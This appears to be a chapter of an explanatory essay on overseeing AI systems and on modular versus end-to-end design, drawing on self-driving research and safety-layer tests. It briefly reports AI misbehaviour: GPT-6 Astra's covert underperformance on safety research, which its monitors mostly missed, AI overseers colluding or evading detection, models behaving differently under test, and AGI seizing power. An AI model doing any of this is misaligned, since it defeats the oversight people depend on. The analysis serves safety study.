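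Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions, even if each is less reliable by itself. The crude but independent checker shows why this can be right. Developers can't always combine such techniques, because some require different training methods and may not work together. They could still keep an incompatible technique in reserve in case the usual approach stops working.

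People most need one AI system to oversee another when they cannot judge the work themselves, so if the overseer fails, they may not notice in time to recover. Designers can prepare for the failures they have thought of, such as two systems cooperating against their users, but the plan may still fail because of one they missed.

The methods engineers use to build reliable systems from unreliable parts do not transfer easily to AI oversight. Storage systems, for example, recover from faulty discs by keeping several copies of data or adding error-correcting codes. Those codes rest on a precise theory of which errors they can detect and correct, and no comparable theory exists for AI oversight. Disc faults are also mostly accidental, whereas an AI system trying to avoid detection would look for the cases that every overseer misses, so its failures would not be spread at random.

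Another reply is that competing AI systems can expose one another's errors, much as rival companies or scientists do. This gives people more information than a single system would, if they can judge the dispute and still have the power to choose between the competitors. Both conditions become harder to meet as the systems become more capable.

These objections justify less confidence in AI overseers, but they do not show that no overseer would be better. An overseer that catches some failures is useful if it adds no serious risk of its own and people do not relax other protections because of it. Developers can measure part of its value by planting known violations and counting how many get past every layer. That count reflects blind spots the layers share, which testing each layer separately would miss, but it covers only violations that people know how to create.

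## The case for and against building AI from separate modules

The retailer's system has components that engineers can test separately, but the language model inside it does not. The model's developers train all its parameters together, and no step inside it has a contract that an engineer could check. Designers therefore have to decide how much work to give one large model and how much to divide among smaller components. Dividing the work makes failures easier to find, but it also has drawbacks, which engineers of self-driving cars have studied for decades.

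### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with high interactive complexity, components affect one another in ways that operators can't easily see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one component quickly affects others and leaves no time to pause or improvise. A nuclear power plant has both properties.

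For AI, this argument favours small, specialised modules that a program assembles for one task and then shuts down. The program can check each handoff between modules, and engineers can replace a bad module without retraining the rest. Faults also have less time to develop in short-lived modules. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company limited each conversation to five turns because long conversations seemed to confuse the model. But resets remove useful information. The bug that kept deleting Claude Code's reasoning left the model with little record of why it had made earlier choices.

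Dividing a system doesn't necessarily make it simpler in Perrow's sense. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way nobody planned, as the mismatched embedding models did. Modules reduce complexity only if most of them can't affect one another, which requires separate data, quotas and permissions as well as separate code.

Dividing a model after training is even harder. A method called Model Disassembling and Assembling extracts the parts of an image classifier that recognise a single category. These parts usually did as well as the original model on that category, but performance sometimes fell when researchers combined many of them.

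### Advanced AI as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to AI far more capable than people. He described "comprehensive AI services", an expanding collection of systems that perform tasks for people, whereas earlier studies had typically imagined a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler called agents "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Comprehensive AI services*. In this view, developers could build agents but wouldn't need them to make progress. The approach appeals on safety grounds because people could test, limit and replace each service separately.

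One objection is that many buyers will want an agent anyway. A buyer who wants a system to earn money with almost no supervision won't be satisfied with a set of bounded services.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently than he expected. Today's compound AI systems only partly support that judgment. They divide work among components, but the same general model often performs many of the services. The model that answers the retailer's questions about refunds could also write software or plan a holiday. Its instructions and permissions limit the service, but its abilities remain general. A flaw in the model can affect every service that uses it.

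### People can correct only the problems they see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth explains why visible failures matter for safety. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this process works, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

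It breaks down if people can't see the problems. Wentworth gives the example of an executive who rewards software developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because it corrects the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook. Parris gave a similar explanation for code that hides errors, and GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research grew during reinforcement learning. Neither case establishes the cause, but both fit Wentworth's argument.

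Boundaries between modules help because they give people more places to look for faults. For example, a row count can expose a fault that is invisible in the final answer. But Wentworth also describes harms that nobody thinks to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Every component could meet its contract, so there would be no failure to report. Leaded petrol is a historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm to people.

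### What the boundaries discard

A modular self-driving system uses separate components to identify objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. End-to-end driving dates to at least 1989, when a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32 camera image and laser range readings.

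Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, reviews the arguments for each design. Engineers can trace a modular system's bad decision to a particular component, but information that a later component needs may be lost at each boundary between components. An object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. If a police officer is waving traffic into another lane, a box labelled "pedestrian" gives the planner the officer's position but not the meaning of the gesture. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also warns that such boxes may not be enough for decisions in complex scenes.

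Separate training can also optimize components for the wrong goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a detector's score may have little to do with how useful the detector is to the planner. Suppose a test contains 900 parked cars far from the route and 100 pedestrians close to it. One detector misses 1% of the cars and 10% of the pedestrians, or 19 objects. Another misses 3% of the cars and 1% of the pedestrians, or 28 objects. The second detector gets a worse score, although it is much safer because it misses one pedestrian instead of ten.

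Joint training can correct this because it uses errors in the planned path to adjust the detector as well as the planner, so the detector is penalized more for missing a pedestrian than for missing a parked car. According to *OmniV2X* (2026), training perception and planning together significantly improved planning in a system called UniAD.

Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design a few years ago. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that codifying human values was very difficult. For example, when to brake depends on speed, comfort and other drivers' behaviour, and nobody can write a good rule for every case.

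Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has also moved away from many small modules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early designs "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. But the company rejects pure end-to-end designs because their decisions are hard to understand.

### Modular and end-to-end systems in the same tests

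*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared four end-to-end research systems with four modular ones in simulated traffic. The cars had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction, often with another vehicle approaching at the speed limit. The researchers chose distances and speeds that always left the car a safe option, so they could attribute any accident to the autopilot.

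| Situation | End-to-end systems | Modular systems |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait or go safely, but two sometimes left the road | All could wait or go safely, and none left the road |
| Changing lanes | Three waited even when they could go safely | One did this |
| Crossing at a yield sign | None gave way safely | Three gave way safely |
| Crossing at traffic lights | None could both wait and go safely | Three could do both |

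Both kinds of system often failed, but the end-to-end ones were less predictable. All four end-to-end systems sometimes failed in a situation after succeeding in a harder version of it, and Apollo was the only modular system that did the same. Engineers usually assume that a system that succeeds in a hard case will also succeed in easier ones, so this pattern makes test results less useful. Two end-to-end systems also seemed to handle traffic lights well until the researchers discovered that both ran red lights.

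These results may not apply to commercial cars. Two of the modular systems were also built into simulators, so perceiving the scene may have been easier for them. Kapse offers twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing between designs. The criteria at least partly matched the builders' choices in seven of ten existing systems, which shows how engineers choose but not whether their choices were good.

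### How much information an interface should carry

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that passing more information across a boundary can hurt performance, which complicates the argument that boundaries do harm by discarding information. In their system, a perception component turns camera images into a top-down grid of the area around the car, and a planner uses the grid to choose a path. They reduced the grid in steps and measured how often the car succeeded on 220 short simulated routes.

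| What the planner received | Pieces of information | Success rate | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| The grid without its outer sides | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| The same, in blocks of 2 × 2 cells | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| The same, in blocks of 4 × 4 cells | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| The same, in blocks of 5 × 5 cells | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

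With the full grid, the planner often relied on distant or irrelevant places. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks from its training data. A smaller grid made this harder and improved the results, until the blocks became too large to be useful. The researchers had trained the perception component first and kept it fixed in these runs, so the improvement didn't come from adapting perception to the planner.

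A good boundary can therefore help a learned component by removing misleading information. But the researchers could find the right size only by letting the whole system drive, because the full grid and the 4 × 4 blocks had almost the same error on recorded drives, although their success rates differed by 21 points.

*MOJITO* (2026) does the opposite and lets the planner use detailed sensor data at every stage. The best boundary probably depends on the planner and its training data, so neither approach works as a general rule.

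### Predicting behaviour outside the test

Engineers build bridges and spacecraft from components they test separately. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI safety should adopt the best practices of these kinds of engineering. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers of highly reliable equipment, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*.

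Byrnes explains that these engineers know exactly what a component must do and what conditions it must withstand. They also have a detailed model that predicts the system's performance from the properties of its components. They compare test measurements with this model, because an unexpected measurement can reveal a problem even if the component passes the test. Byrnes's colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe this way. They couldn't test it in the sun's outer atmosphere, but it worked there the first time.

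Testing a component separately gives strong evidence that it will work when engineers understand it well enough to predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tested, but they don't understand large learned models this well. The National Academies report gives the example of a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. It could pass every test in which the bears stood in snow and still fail on bears photographed in summer.

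The report recommends giving each learned component a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which would raise an alarm when the component's output may be unreliable. Such a detector would be useful but difficult to test, because once engineers have collected an unfamiliar kind of input, they usually want to train the component on it, and then it is no longer unfamiliar.

One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that engineers could make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, perhaps succeeding 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replies that a car could be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability in a specific situation from robustness when the situation changes, and thinks language models are much more reliable than robust. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

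This objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Byrnes is mainly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could found and run a company for years. Nobody could specify everything it should do, and its first real opportunity to seize power would be unlike any safe test. By contrast, the retailer's questions next month will mostly resemble last month's, and people can usually correct a wrong answer, so its engineers can learn a lot by trial and error. Byrnes doesn't dispute that this works when engineers can test the exact thing that matters at low stakes.

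Other commenters suggest specifying only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI could find loopholes in any list of rules, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of those rules. Another suggestion is a switch that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers can understand and test a switch much more thoroughly than the AI it controls, but people would still need to notice that the AI was failing in time to use the switch.

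### Models with readable intermediate outputs

Many driving systems combine modular and end-to-end designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that many supposedly end-to-end systems still contain maps, representations of objects or safety filters. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes models that are easier to interpret because they learn to detect objects and estimate depth as well as drive.

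Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar compromise. The system's components pass one another embeddings, which people can't easily read, and Waymo can train them together. The system also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads, which other programs use to check its decisions.

This keeps much of the benefit of joint training but gives up some certainty about what the readable output means. If the planner also uses the embeddings, a car could list a cyclist correctly and still plan a path that hits the cyclist. Engineers can test for this by deleting the cyclist from the list. If the plan doesn't change, the planner wasn't relying on that entry. They could make the planner use only the list, but then it would lose everything the list leaves out. Readable outputs also take computing time. Holtz and colleagues removed most of theirs because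 the outputs slowed the system considerably and didn't clearly improve its driving.

A language model's written reasoning has the same weakness. OpenAI's monitors could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning but still missed most of its covert underperformance.

### A simple component that can override a learned one

Engineers can also limit a learned component without understanding how it works. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a monitor determines when a simple, safe controller should take over from one that performs well but has no safety guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such limits where engineers can't fully verify a learned system.

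Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested this idea on a simulated car. Their safety layer finds obstacles by grouping laser readings with a fixed geometric method. The method is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The layer will detect any obstacle one metre high within 40 metres. If the car brakes immediately at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from a speed of √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. For an obstacle half a metre high, the guaranteed detection distance is only 15 metres and the safe speed is about 44 km/h.

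To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed the learned driver's actions from an empty road. They ran each test ten times.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that uses learned lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

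The safety layer prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for obstacles that posed no danger. The researchers had deliberately put these obstacles close to the car's lane, so unnecessary stops would probably be less common in ordinary driving.

With lane positions from the learned driver, the safety layer could respond to most of these obstacles by releasing the throttle instead of braking to a stop. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. But the guarantee covers only failures to detect obstacles, so it no longer applies if lane detection fails too, and an unusual scene could make both fail. It also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stay still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

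A separate planner had a practical advantage because the researchers could give it the location of an obstacle and get a new path. They could read lane positions from their end-to-end driver, but they couldn't give it an obstacle's location. In a test with the separate planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

In other tests, this design also reduced performance. The robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) stayed within its safety limit but sometimes remained in its slower safe mode for long periods. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) found that a method that was safe in simulation needed extra safety margins on real equipment, because the mathematical model left out some of the equipment's behaviour.

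Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best AI models hallucinate. But the checking layer also uses AI, so it can probably judge more situations than a simple detector but is much harder to verify. In 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the checking layer contributed.

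Engineers can limit AI agents in a similar way. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that reviews an agent's changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is sensible can still be wrong. Likewise, the retailer's database can reject every attempt by the assistant to alter past sales, but no such rule can guarantee that the assistant interprets the refund policy correctly.
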